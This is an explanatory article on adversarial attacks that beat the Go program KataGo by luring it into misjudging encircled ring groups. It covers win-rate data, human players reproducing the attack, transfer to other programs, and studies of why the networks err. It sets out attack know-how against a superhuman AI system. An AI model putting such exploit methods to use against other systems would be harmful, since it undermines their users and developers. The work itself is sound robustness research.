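| Original KataGo | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
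| Original KataGo | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original KataGo | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The adversary did slightly better against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits than against the patched version, so its success does not come from the patch. The researchers estimate that KataGo at this setting is much stronger than any human player. The complaint about scoring does not apply here, because the adversary captures a large group and would win under human rules too.

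More search reduces the adversary's win rate, but the last two figures are imprecise because each comes from only 50 games. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% at a million visits and from about 58% to 84% at ten million, so the drop between them could be due to chance. The researchers also ran many more search threads in parallel at ten million visits to finish the games in reasonable time, which tends to weaken a program at a given number of visits. But few users could defend against the adversary with that much search, because ten million visits can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

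Training the cyclic adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, about 14% of the computation used to train the KataGo network it attacked. Earlier in the same run, after using 7.6% of KataGo's training computation, the adversary already won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

The adversary played about a million training games, compared with 56.6 million for the KataGo network. That network comes from a much longer run than the 2019 one, which took 4.2 million games. The adversary's share of computation is much larger than its share of games because KataGo searched heavily before every move in the late stages of the curriculum.

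Most games end with a large margin, whichever side wins. In sample games on the website's *Cyclic attack* page, all against KataGo with ten million visits, the adversary won six by 89.5 to 167.5 points and lost two by 127.5 and 282.5. The adversary gives up most of the board to build the trap, so it has little left if the trap fails. An expert who examined ten of its losses found that in four, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn but let KataGo save it. In the other six, KataGo broke the encirclement, usually with moves it might have played anyway to finish a won game.

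The adversary builds rings and wins games only on boards of 12-by-12 or larger, so the 9-by-9 experiments could not have shown whether methods that use stored starting positions protect a program against this attack.

### One game from start to finish

Kellin Pelrine, a 6-dan player on the team, annotated a typical win for the adversary. According to *Game analysis*, on the same website, the patched KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits, and the adversary, late in its training, played White with 600.

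White's opening moves were poor. By move 9, KataGo estimated its own chance of winning at above 90%, and Pelrine agrees that a strong human player would have had a large advantage from there.

At move 20 White began a tactic that appears in game after game and leaves a square of four White stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones are dead. Elsewhere White played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, so Black took the centre. Pelrine suspects this helps White later, because KataGo, playing Black, is so strong in the centre that it does not answer every White move there.

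At move 74 White started to use the "dead" stones as part of an encirclement. Black's stones around them gradually joined into a ring in the top left, cut off from Black's other groups. Over more than 100 moves White closed in on the ring from outside.

At move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring and won by a huge margin. Pelrine says the rescue would have been trivial for any human of KataGo's usual strength, and thinks someone with only a few months' experience might have found it. KataGo played elsewhere, and after that it could no longer save the ring. The game lasted another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points.

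In another game on the page, KataGo's forecasts swung back and forth before the capture. At move 248, with 4,096 visits, it estimated its chance of winning at 91%. The estimate was below 1% at move 250, above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% again at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on the next move. The search evidently found the capture at some moves and missed it at later ones, so a 99% forecast at one move was not a reliable guide to the next.

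### How the strategy developed

The ring attack emerged late in the adversary's training. To trace its development, an expert on the team read five games against each of four victims at about every 10% of that training. In every win against a patched victim, the adversary made a decisive capture that the victim had misjudged.

At first the opponent beat only the earliest checkpoint in the curriculum. The expert found no consistent plan in these games, only captures that the victim did not predict.

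By about 220 million training steps, the adversary was regularly beating the strongest network when it played without search. The adversary got the victim to build one large group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with ko fights and single stones in atari. Often the victim filled one of its own last two liberties to connect two groups, and the adversary captured everything. The large group was sometimes a ring but usually wasn't. The attack almost never worked when the victim searched with 4,096 visits.

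The adversary relied mainly on rings from about 270 million training steps, but it struggled against victims that used search until nearly 500 million. The expert attributes the delay to traps that were too short. A victim with 4,096 visits seemed to lose only to traps in which its last chance to escape came at least three moves before the capture. Late in training, the adversary learned to set longer traps. In 25 wins against KataGo with ten million visits, the last chance to escape came an average of 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 in 25 wins by a slightly earlier version of the adversary against weaker search.

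The full run lasted 545 million steps. If the researchers had stopped at 450 million, they might have concluded that a few thousand search visits were enough to protect KataGo. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the attacker has trained for a long time.

The starting point can also affect which flaw an adversary finds. The website's *Iterated adversarial training* page describes a later adversary that started from an early stage, before the attack used rings, and arrived at a different version of the attack. A comment on *Beyond the Board* suggests that each adversary finds one or two flaws more or less arbitrarily and then concentrates on them, leaving many others undiscovered.

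### Why early checkpoints survive

As the adversary improved against the strongest network, its win rate against the earliest checkpoint fell, even though that checkpoint is by far the weaker player. The expert doubts that the checkpoint judges the dangerous positions any better than the strongest network does, but it plays more defensive moves when it is far ahead. Many of these moves are unnecessary, like those human beginners play when they cannot tell whether a group is safe.

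The attack in use at 220 million steps was especially vulnerable to this habit. To set up the large target group, the adversary had to give its opponent an enormous lead. It also left many stones in atari, and capturing them often happened to save the group. The early checkpoint made many of these captures even when other moves were worth more points. It still lost some games, which fits with its escapes being accidental.

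This explanation rests on one expert's reading of a small sample, and nobody has tested it directly. If it is right, training against skilled opponents may have made KataGo easier to exploit in this one respect. An unnecessary defensive move wastes a turn against a strong player, so self-play would tend to eliminate such moves and the protection they provide.

A second reason is that adversaries specialise in beating the network they train against. The pass-adversary first trained against a checkpoint from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's development and finished its training against the strongest network. It then won nearly every game against the strongest network but only about 22% against the earlier checkpoint. The researchers also trained a separate adversary against each of these two networks, and each adversary did better against its own training opponent.

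The cyclic adversary was less specialised. Versions of it that beat the strongest network playing without search also did well against the checkpoint from a quarter of the way through training, though not against the earliest one. How well an attack transfers depends on both the attack and the victim. Testing a new version of a program would require training an adversary against that version, because an old adversary may fail only because it specialised in the previous version.

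## Checking that the winning opponent is weak

A program that plays better Go than KataGo could also win 97% of its games against it. Wang and colleagues accept that a more efficient training method might produce such a program with a fraction of the compute used to train KataGo, and they would hesitate to call that an attack. Its wins would show that KataGo was no longer the best player, but they would be little evidence of a hidden flaw. The researchers therefore had to check that the cyclic adversary was not just stronger before treating its wins as evidence about robustness.

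### The loop test

The test uses the non-transitive loop described earlier. The adversary has to beat the victim, the victim has to beat some baseline player, and the baseline player has to beat the adversary.

General strength cannot produce that pattern. The Elo system, which is widely used for rating chess and Go players, predicts results from the difference d between A's rating and B's:

expected score of A against B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

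The cyclic adversary scored 97.3% against KataGo at 4,096 visits, which corresponds to a lead of about 620 Elo points. If general strength explained that score, the adversary should beat everyone KataGo beats, and more often. One loss to a beginner could be bad luck, but regular losses to beginners would be inconsistent with such a high rating.

The test works best with a weak baseline player, because three programs of nearly equal strength might form a loop through ordinary differences in style. A loop that includes both a superhuman program and a beginner needs a more specific explanation.

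Finding a loop is good evidence that an opponent is exploiting a flaw, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that it isn't. An attacker could know about a flaw in KataGo and also be a good player, in which case few baseline players would beat the attacker.

### Games against a novice and on a public server

Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice at Go, played two games against the fully trained cyclic adversary and won by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. According to *Human games*, a page on the team's website, he also beat the earlier pass-adversary twice, by 253.5 and 314.5 points on a board with 361 intersections. His margins were smaller against the cyclic adversary, which may have learned a little more ordinary Go.

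Two games are a small sample, and Wang knew what kind of trap to expect. The team also put the adversary on KGS, a public Go server, where anyone could play it for a month. It played more than 2,300 games, and the server ranked it at about 17 kyu, the level of a novice who has learned the basics. Some users had their own bots play it and confirmed that it could beat strong programs. If those games counted towards its rank, they would have raised it, so 17 kyu may overstate how well the adversary plays against people.

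KataGo beats professionals, so nobody needed a new experiment to show that it beats novices. Adam Gleave, who led the work, told Scientific American in 2024 that the adversaries the team trained later were "still pretty weak" and that the researchers had beaten them fairly easily.

A significant limitation of the evaluation is that the adversary might have lost to people because it kept predicting the wrong moves. Its search needs a model of the opponent, and in those games it used KataGo's network without search, so it predicted that a novice would reply as KataGo would.

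Wang and colleagues answer that their adversaries transfer poorly even between versions of KataGo, so they doubt that an accurate model of human opponents would have helped much. They did not test this by giving the adversary a model of a human novice and repeating the games.

Another reason to discount the objection is that KataGo's ordinary search uses its own network for both sides, so it also predicts that a novice will reply like KataGo, and it wins anyway. The adversary's moves are good only if the opponent makes particular mistakes, whereas a strong player's moves hold up against most replies. The test is meant to detect that dependence on mistakes. If a better model of novices did let the adversary beat them, it would have acquired another specialised attack, not the ability to play Go well.

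### Strange moves without a target

Perhaps KataGo has trouble with any opponent that plays strangely. Wang and colleagues tested this with four simple scripts, which they based loosely on their trained adversaries' behaviour:

| Script | How it chooses a move |
|---|---|
| Random | Any legal move, all equally likely |
| Edge | A random legal move as near the edge of the board as possible |
| Spiral | Like the edge script, but in a fixed anticlockwise order |
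| Mirror | The opponent's last move reflected across a diagonal |

If KataGo passes and the script would win by ending the game, the script passes too.

The edge script did best, winning 45% of its games as White against the original KataGo playing without search. But the scripts usually won only because of komi, and they almost never won as Black. None of them worked well once KataGo used even four visits per move, whereas the cyclic adversary still won nearly all its games when KataGo used about a thousand times as many.

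The passing flaw described earlier explains most of the scripts' success. When the researchers stopped KataGo from passing early, no script worked well against it, even when it played without search, although the mirror script won very occasionally. The earlier checkpoint that had lost every game to the random script also lost every game to the edge script. With the same restriction on passing, it sometimes lost to the mirror script but never to the others.

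Playing strangely is therefore not enough to win. Similarly, simulated robots that moved at random rarely won at sumo. There are far more ways to play strangely than to trap a ring, and a script that chooses moves at random is unlikely to make the dozens of coordinated moves that a trap requires. However, four scripts can't represent every kind of odd play, and none of these tried to lure KataGo into building a ring.

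### A strong player who learned the attack

According to the claim about unvisited positions, only opponents that are weak overall find the mistakes. Kellin Pelrine, the 6-dan player on the research team, is a counterexample if "find" includes exploiting a mistake that someone else discovered. He studied records of the adversary's games and then played the attack without computer help during play.

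Most of Pelrine's games were against JBXKata005, a customised version of KataGo unconnected with the team. It was ranked 9 dan on KGS and was the strongest bot available there at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. In the other, he captured the ring as planned, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

In the method Wang and colleagues describe, he first places a small group of stones and lets the program surround it, which creates the ring. He then surrounds the ring from outside and makes its capture certain before the program defends. Meanwhile, he has to secure enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game, as the one loss shows.

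In a game against KataGo with 100,000 visits per move, Pelrine had the inner group in place by move 36. By move 95 he had arranged the position so that KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in the ring. He had surrounded the ring by move 122, and by move 210 KataGo could no longer save it and resigned. KataGo's mistake was failing to protect the ring afterwards, not completing it. A player checking KataGo's moves against normal good play could therefore have approved of the move that filled the gap.

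Pelrine also gave JBXKata005 head starts of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. In the nine-stone game, the program had his inner group surrounded from the start, which made the setup slightly harder. His encirclement at move 141 was full of defects, and the program could easily have saved itself by living inside or by capturing key stones. It did neither and had lost the ring by move 227.

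These handicap games can distinguish exploiting a flaw from playing better, even when the attacker is not weak. A 6-dan player would normally receive about three stones from a 9-dan player. Pelrine instead gave nine, a difference of about twelve stones. A top professional with a nine-stone head start would beat practically anyone, so general skill cannot explain Pelrine's win.

It helps to keep an opponent's strength separate from its aim:

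| Opponent | General strength | Plays towards the flaw? | Result against KataGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random and edge scripts | Very weak | No | Little success once KataGo searches |
| Cyclic adversary | About 17 kyu | Yes | Wins 97.3% at 4,096 visits |
| Top professionals | Best human players | No | Typically lose even games |
| Pelrine | Strong amateur | Yes | Won 14 of 15 against JBXKata005 |

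The two successful opponents differ greatly in strength, but both steer towards rings. The adversary's weakness makes its strategy easier to recognise but does not help it win.

Opponents that try to play well against everybody are unlikely to find the mistake, but a strong player can learn to exploit it once an opponent designed to beat KataGo has found it. Pelrine did so without seeing KataGo's parameters or its network's output, and without playing many practice games. The attack is evidently a plan that a person can understand and adapt, rather than a fixed sequence of moves.

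### How far the attack carries over to other programs

If the adversary exploited a quirk of KataGo alone, it should be useless against programs that other people had trained. Wang and colleagues tested it against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo without further training. They also left the adversary's search unchanged, so it still predicted replies as if the opponent were KataGo.

Both opponents were very strong. Leela Zero used up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF used 80,000. At these settings, each won most of its games against KataGo with 128 visits, which the researchers already consider superhuman. The adversary won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF. With so few wins, the true rates could plausibly be from about 3% to 12% for Leela Zero and 1% to 8% for ELF, so the results don't establish which program was more vulnerable.

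Even 3.5% is far too high for a 17-kyu novice, who should not win any of these games. A 3.5% score implies a rating about 580 Elo points below the opponent's. The top human player was rated 3,845 when the researchers wrote, so someone who scored 3.5% against that player would be rated about 3,270. By the researchers' figures, that is between the 100th and 300th best players in the world.

Pelrine's results suggest that Leela Zero is not much sturdier than KataGo, despite the adversary's low win percentages against it. *Human games* reports that he won six of nine games against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits and also beat it with 100,000. His win rate is not directly comparable with the adversary's because the conditions were different. But a person can notice that a new opponent replies differently and change the plan, while the adversary had trained against KataGo and could not adjust during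 the match. Other people have since used the attack by hand against ELF, Leela Zero, Sai and the Chinese program FineArt.

An attack that works poorly against other programs can still reveal a flaw that many of them share. To succeed, it must lead its opponent into the right kind of position and then exploit the mistake there. A program that plays differently may avoid that position even if it would evaluate it no better.

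### Shin Jinseo's match in July 2026

David Wu told Scientific American that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "in the worst cases". In the summer of 2026, two easily confused stories about people beating Go programs made the news.

In July, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one. Pelrine had already beaten KataGo by 2023 without a head start, though PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls Shin the first human to defeat it. *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026) more carefully describes him as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game, though with a two-stone handicap.

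The handicap matters a great deal. Shin had two black stones on the board before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received only half a point of komi. In *go lives*, Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse, who estimated that this advantage was worth about 18 or 18.5 points.

The playing conditions also helped Shin. 이 (2026) reports in *'인간이 AI 이겼다' 신진서, 카타고에 역전 우승…공식 2점 접바둑 첫 2연승* that he had five hours per game, while KataGo ran on four consumer graphics cards, had to move within 20 seconds, and could not calculate during Shin's turns. Morse adds that the organisers turned down some of the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively in handicap games.

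KataGo opened the first game with an unusual move in the corner. Shin took this to mean that KataGo would try to exploit him rather than play the best moves. According to Morse, Shin responded too defensively, then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre, and lost.

For the second game he changed his approach and chose the Flying Dagger, the long corner opening that Go programs used to misplay. This time he wanted to fill up space. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that a large, settled corner left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin knew the sequence by heart and, according to Morse, had learned the answers from KataGo itself. KataGo attacked fiercely in the middle of the game, and Shin said later that at one point he thought he would lose. He defended successfully, played the final stage accurately and won by 4.5 points.

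Shin played the third game even more quietly. He avoided large fights, built territory along the top and in the centre, and won by 11.5 points. 이 reports that an AI estimate of his chance of winning never fell below 99%.

Neither 이 nor 羊城晚报 mentions a ring, and the course of the games does not fit the attack. A program that misjudges a ring rates its own chances as excellent until shortly before the capture, but in the third game the estimate favoured Shin throughout. Shin also won by far less than the adversary usually does. A small ring could have formed without affecting the result, but Shin did not win the match by capturing one.

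Judging by the scores, KataGo seems to have outplayed Shin even in the games he won. In the second game, Shin started about 18.5 points ahead and finished 4.5 ahead, so KataGo gained about 14 points during play. It gained about seven in the third. Morse notes that White normally gets about 7.5 points of komi in an even game, so judging by that margin, Shin would have been close to KataGo in an even game without komi. Morse doesn't believe Shin is that close.

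Winning twice was still remarkable. Professionals often play casual two-stone games online against FineArt, and Morse says FineArt wins about 90% of them. A player with a 10% chance in each game would win at least two games out of three only about 3% of the time. The comparison is rough, because Shin is much better than the average professional and had far more time than the usual minute per move in those games. But a hidden flaw in KataGo isn't needed to explain the result, since Shin is an extremely strong player who started with a lead and kept part of it.

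His strategy also shows how strong opponents avoid the positions where KataGo fails. 羊城晚报 observes that when an AI starts a fight or ignores a group that is not yet safe, it almost certainly has a follow-up prepared. Strong humans therefore avoid fights and try to hold on to their handicap. This caution makes sense against ordinary weaknesses, but when KataGo ignores a ring that is about to die, the same caution would lead a strong player to assume that the ring is safe.

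Morse thinks Shin calculated sequences of moves better than KataGo in this match, and that KataGo's advantage was in judging which resulting position was better. If he is right, the ring attack succeeds against the ability that usually makes KataGo superior.

### Ke Jie's remarks in August 2026

*围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), an article that a user account posted on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports livestream remarks by Ke Jie, a former world number one who lost 3–0 to AlphaGo in 2017. Ke said that people could now beat the best Go programs by pretending to be stupid. They play chaotic moves, the program follows along, and it gradually loses. He called this exploiting a bug rather than winning through real strength.

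The article does not mention rings, but the details match the research on KataGo. Ke said that people discovered the method by pitting a very weak AI against a strong one, then found that humans could use it too. He also said that it works even when the human gives the program nine stones. Pelrine had done that. Ke distinguished a bug from real strength, as the loop test does. The article does not report any games in which Ke used the method himself.

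His advice to play chaotically is misleading, though. The random and edge scripts played far more chaotically than Pelrine did, and KataGo needed only a few visits to beat them. Pelrine's moves follow a plan even when they look foolish, and he has to keep enough territory elsewhere for the capture to win the game, so somebody who imitated only the bad moves would lose.

Ke also believes he would certainly have beaten AlphaGo in 2017 if he had known about the bug. This is possible, since several programs built on closely related methods misjudge rings, but DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so outsiders can't test it. Wins against older programs also don't show that the method still works as well against versions of KataGo that have since trained on ring positions.

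KataGo does not need an opponent who seems harmless to misjudge a ring, and the other programs that Wu tested by hand misjudged rings with no opponent playing. This is at odds with Ke's explanation, as reported in the article, that the program does not know what its opponent is doing and is fooled by moves that look innocent.

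## Finding out why the program misjudges these positions

KataGo misjudges rings even when somebody sets one up on the board and simply asks for an evaluation, so the cause must lie in the program itself. There are three main candidates. Training may have contained too few rings, the structure of the network may make rings hard to judge, or the program may search too little to notice the danger. Each suggests an experiment:

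| Possible cause | Experiment | Expected result if the cause is right |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples | Train a network on many games that contain such positions | It learns to judge them |
| Network structure | Change the type of network but not the kind of training | The error shrinks or disappears |
| Too little search | Give the program more visits in a position it got wrong | It finds the right move |

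The causes can also combine. A network may need many more examples of a pattern that its structure handles badly, and a wrong estimate matters less if the search can look far enough ahead to correct it.

### What more search corrects

More search helps only if it follows a line of play as far as the capture. The ring's stones are then off the board, so the network no longer has to judge whether they are safe.

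The adversary wins less often when KataGo searches more, but that alone doesn't show that KataGo judges rings better. Wang and colleagues point out that the adversary predicts a searching opponent's replies less accurately, and that an opponent with more search may form fewer rings. They therefore tested ten individual positions, which an expert picked from games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move. Each was KataGo's last chance to win. The adversary in these games was an earlier version trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. The researchers also tested six positions in which the last chance came three moves before the capture.

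| KataGo's visits | Winning move ranked first, ten positions | Winning move ranked first, six three-move traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

KataGo had still not solved two of the ten positions. It chose a losing move in one and a delaying move that settled nothing in the other. It failed to solve the last three-move trap at a million visits but found the right move at 2.5 million.

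The fully trained adversary sets longer traps. Wang and colleagues took five positions from games the adversary had won when KataGo used a million visits, and gave KataGo a billion visits to find a winning move. KataGo chose a losing move in all five. A billion visits is about a hundred times what programs typically use in computer tournaments.

A rough calculation shows why the extra search achieves so little. If each turn offers five plausible moves, there are about 390,000 ways to play the next eight moves and 1.2 billion ways to play the next 13. An attacker who makes the trap five moves longer therefore cancels out a 3,000-fold increase in search. Real search tries only selected lines, but here the network's mistaken estimates guide the selection.

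Too little search is therefore part of the problem, and searching more helps against short traps. But KataGo also lacks a correct estimate to start from, whereas people can see that such a ring is in danger without reading anywhere near a million positions.

### Breaking the ring

To test whether the ring shape itself causes the error, Wu edited positions that KataGo misjudged so that the surrounding stones no longer formed a closed loop. The group in the middle remained surrounded, and the other tactically important features didn't change. In many positions the misjudgement went away. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or were shared with the stones inside.

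One commenter had objected that the ring shape could not fully explain the misjudgments, because KataGo solves other problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supported his view, because KataGo handles such problems when there is no large ring and fails consistently when there is one.

Wang and colleagues made similar pairs of positions. In one pair, taken from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the ring. This affects the score by at most one point and does not change the liberty counts, the fate of any group or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

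These pairs matter for the claim about unvisited positions. Both positions in a pair are about equally unusual, and neither probably appeared in KataGo's training, yet KataGo misjudges only the one with the closed ring, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the difference.

KataGo also misjudged a ring with one stone missing, perhaps because it treats stones that can easily connect as already connected. Earlier in its training, the adversary won by capturing large groups that usually weren't rings. KataGo may have a broader problem with the liberties of large groups, which rings make much worse.

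### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu's explanation starts from the fact that KataGo's network was convolutional. A convolutional network processes the board in layers. At each layer, the calculation for a point uses only information from that point and its immediate neighbours, so information about a distant stone has to travel one step at a time. Wu compares this to a game of telephone. (KataGo also pools some information over the whole board, but a pooled figure does not show which stones are connected.)

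The network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. At each stone, it would add that stone's liberties to the total arriving from one direction and send the result onwards.

This method also works on a branching group. Suppose a central stone has one liberty and is connected to three others, to its west, east and south. The western stone has two liberties, the eastern and southern stones have one each, and no two stones share a liberty. The central stone receives 2, 1 and 1 from its neighbours and adds its own 1, for a total of 5. The western stone receives 3 from the centre and adds its own 2, which also makes 5. Each liberty is counted only once because there is only one route between any two stones.

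Suppose a ring of 20 stones has five liberties, and one stone in it has no liberties of its own. Totals travel around the ring in both directions. After 20 steps, each liberty has reached this stone twice, once from each side, so its total is 10. If the totals keep circulating, its total reaches 20 after 40 steps.

An error of this size could decide a game. If the ring has five liberties and is in a capturing race against a group with seven, it dies. A network that counts ten liberties for the ring would predict that it wins easily.

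To get the right answer, the network would have to track which liberties it had already counted, which takes a more complicated method and more of the network's capacity. Wu notes that programmers often write code with the same fault. It works on branching structures but fails on loops because it never checks whether it has already visited a place. If large, vulnerable rings occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, the simple method gives the right answer in almost all of the training data. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and the training data contains huge numbers of these rings.

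Wu said he was more than 70% confident that convolutional networks and scarce data together are the main reason for the error, even if the details of this account are wrong. He called the specific counting method a hypothesis for which he had no explicit evidence.

Wang and colleagues mention that a separate, hand-written routine gives KataGo's network liberty counts as input. But Wu's 2019 paper on KataGo lists such inputs only for groups with one, two or three liberties. A ring in the middle of a long race usually has more, so the network would have to estimate the number. This might also help explain why KataGo often notices the danger only shortly before the capture.

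### What changes inside the network

Because closing a ring changes KataGo's evaluation so much, some part of its network must respond differently when the ring is closed. Wang and colleagues looked for that part by comparing activations, the numbers each layer produces and passes to the next. The network they studied has 256 channels in each of its main layers, and each channel holds one number for every point on the board.

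In the pair of positions from a real game, which differed by only one stone, the activations were still fairly similar at layer 25. At layer 26, two or three channels differed strongly across the entire board. The same channels stood out in a simple position the researchers had built by hand and, more faintly, in a position where the ring was safe.

The researchers then tried a control pair of positions that differed only by an irrelevant move, with the ring already broken in both. This time the channels showed nothing unusual, so they appear to respond to the closed ring rather than to just any small change on the board.

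Another comparison used the same position with two networks, the original version of KataGo and a later version that had trained on ring positions. The two differed in the same channels at layer 26, so the extra training had apparently altered the part of the calculation that responds to rings.

The mistake may begin earlier in the network. Across a series of versions, those with ring training began to differ slightly from the others after about layer 11 and differed clearly from layer 21 or 22. Wang and colleagues therefore caution that the channels at layer 26 may be only where the effect is strongest, not its root cause. They compared the activations without altering them, so their work doesn't show whether changing these channels would correct the evaluation.

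These findings are consistent with Wu's hypothesis but don't confirm it. A double count would produce a signal that depends on whether the loop is closed, but so would any other mechanism that makes rings look safe. To confirm it, researchers would have to find activations that behave like liberty totals and show that they grow as they pass around the ring. In the online discussion where Wu explained his idea, another commenter said a group had looked into a related question about liberty counting but had made little progress.

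### A program without convolutions

A transformer is a network in which each part of the input can draw on every other part at every layer, so information doesn't have to pass from neighbour to neighbour. Wu said he had no idea whether a transformer would have less trouble with rings. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained one to find out.

Researchers replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a 16-layer vision transformer, a design first developed for images, which divides the board into two-by-two squares of points. The new program learned by KataGo's method but only from games against itself, so it could not have copied the error from games by convolutional programs. It also trained without the special starting positions that KataGo's developers use to correct known weaknesses.

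Tseng and colleagues estimate that the resulting program, with 65,536 visits, would have a slightly higher rating than any human has ever held. *Vision transformer*, a page on the team's website, reports that the program won two of three games against professionals. In the game it lost, it fell behind in the Flying Dagger opening. So a second known weakness had appeared in a different type of network that lacked KataGo's corrective examples.

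The original cyclic adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After further training against the transformer, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. Pelrine also beat the transformer by hand at that setting.

The vulnerability therefore does not require convolution. KataGo could still be making the double count, since different networks can make the same mistake for different reasons. A transformer might also learn a simple rule that fails on rings, even though its structure lets it compare distant stones directly.

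A 16-layer network might also be too shallow to analyse a large ring. If so, it should do better on small boards, where there is less to analyse. But the adversary also beat the transformer on 13-by-13 boards, and the researchers constructed an 11-by-11 position with a ring that the transformer misjudged at 512 visits. They think a few more layers would make little difference, but they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer or another design would solve the problem.

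The transformer had less training than KataGo. Its training took 563 GPU-days, while the adversary's took 2,632, most of them in earlier training against KataGo. The adversary's wins still came from rings, so its extra training did not simply make it a better Go player. It is also unclear whether more self-play would have protected the transformer, because it lost more often to the original adversary as it grew stronger during training.

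Tseng and colleagues found the same trend in a convolutional network trained similarly for comparison. It became vulnerable at a lower playing strength than the transformer, which suggests that transformers may resist slightly better at equal strength. The adversary trained against the transformer also beat the convolutional network, so its attack did not depend on a weakness specific to transformers.

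### A mixed network trained on human games

A network's structure can still make a considerable difference. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) compared two small networks with ten blocks each. This Wu is not the one who developed KataGo. One network was entirely convolutional, and the other had three transformer blocks among its ten. Both trained on the same million online games between strong human players.

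The researchers tested both networks on 24 games in which the cyclic adversary had built a ring against KataGo. Each network predicted who would own the ring's points at the end, on a scale from −1 for White to 1 for Black. The mean squared error was 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for the mixed one. The worst possible error is 4, and a network that always predicted 0, which favors neither player, would score 1. So the convolutional network often predicted the wrong owner with high confidence, while the mixed network did about as well as if it had always predicted 0.

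In a second test, each network played the adversary 30 times from each of the 24 openings, with the ring already on the board. The adversary's attack succeeded 70.44% of the time against the convolutional network and 23.91% against the mixed one. Both networks were trained on the same games, so the difference comes from their structure.

However, the adversary had not trained against either network. Tseng and colleagues' transformer also looked fairly safe until the adversary trained against it. The 23.91% figure could therefore rise considerably if an attacker adapted to the mixed network.

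Because convolution is no longer a sufficient explanation, Tseng and colleagues name self-play as a likely remaining cause. A program that faces only an opponent with the same strength and way of reasoning may explore too little and settle on a method of judging groups that fails on rings. But Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from human games, never played against itself, and still misjudged rings, so self-play is not necessary for the error either. Both kinds of training rely on skilled play, which rarely produces large rings in danger. This evidence is limited, though, because a network this small might misjudge rings simply because it is weak overall.

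Ju and colleagues also studied ladders, in which one player chases a group diagonally across the board and each move forces the next. Ladders are among the first tactics beginners learn, and the researchers found about 1.7 million in the human games. They froze each network and trained a small additional layer to predict from its activations whether the chased stones would escape. The predictions were 59.15% accurate with the convolutional network and 80.01% accurate with the mixed one.

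Ladders are common, so a shortage of examples is a less convincing explanation for the convolutional network's difficulty with them. Some long-range patterns seem to be hard for a convolutional network even with plenty of examples. However, good players rarely play out a ladder they know will fail, so the games may contain fewer outcomes than the number of ladders suggests.

KataGo has since moved to transformers. Its training site announced the first official release to support them in July 2026, and its strongest confidently rated network is now a transformer. The announcements concern playing strength and efficiency. Training an adversary against one of these networks would show how robust the network is, but it would not easily show how much of the effect came from structure and how much from data, because KataGo's training already included ring positions before the switch.

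### What networks learn from the missing positions

The adversaries' own networks help show whether KataGo misjudges these positions because they are scarce in its training, since the adversaries' training games contained many positions that KataGo almost never saw. The clearest figures come from the pass-adversary, which tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. In every sampled game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5% after its last move, but it lost nearly all of them.

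Near the end of these games, the mean squared error of KataGo's prediction was 49,742, compared with 3.18 for the adversary's. Taking square roots gives typical errors of about 223 points for KataGo and 1.8 for the adversary. Wang and colleagues suspect that KataGo got these positions wrong because the games were so unlike its self-play games.

This is good evidence that examples can correct a very large error, but it is not direct evidence about rings. To predict these results, a network has to learn how the scoring rules treat stray stones and that KataGo will pass, but it does not have to work out whether a long loop of stones can survive.

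The cyclic adversary is a closer comparison. Its convolutional network has about 1 million parameters, compared with 46.6 million in the KataGo network it attacked. In the game where KataGo's estimate swung repeatedly between near-certain victory and near-certain defeat, the adversary's estimate changed much more slowly and was less confident. Across the games that KataGo lost with 4,096 visits, its predictions were worse than in ordinary self-play until about 40 or 50 moves before the end.

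The adversary's advantage may come partly from knowing its opponent. Its network learns to predict the result of a game against KataGo, so it can rate a position as winning even if a careful opponent would save it. The adversary may also misjudge rings itself, which the expert who studied its losses listed as one possible reason why it sometimes failed to capture a ring when it could have. Training on many rings evidently helps a network a great deal, but it may not teach the network a rule that works for every ring.

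### How far the lack of visits explains the error

The rarity of these positions is a good explanation for why training left the error in place. Suppose a vulnerable ring occurs in 0.1% of games and is present in a fifth of the positions in each of them. Then one training position in 5,000 contains such a ring. If the network predicts a certain win and the game ends in a loss, the squared error is (−1 − 1)² = 4. Even if the network made this mistake in every such position, the average training loss would rise by only 4/5,000, or 0.0008.

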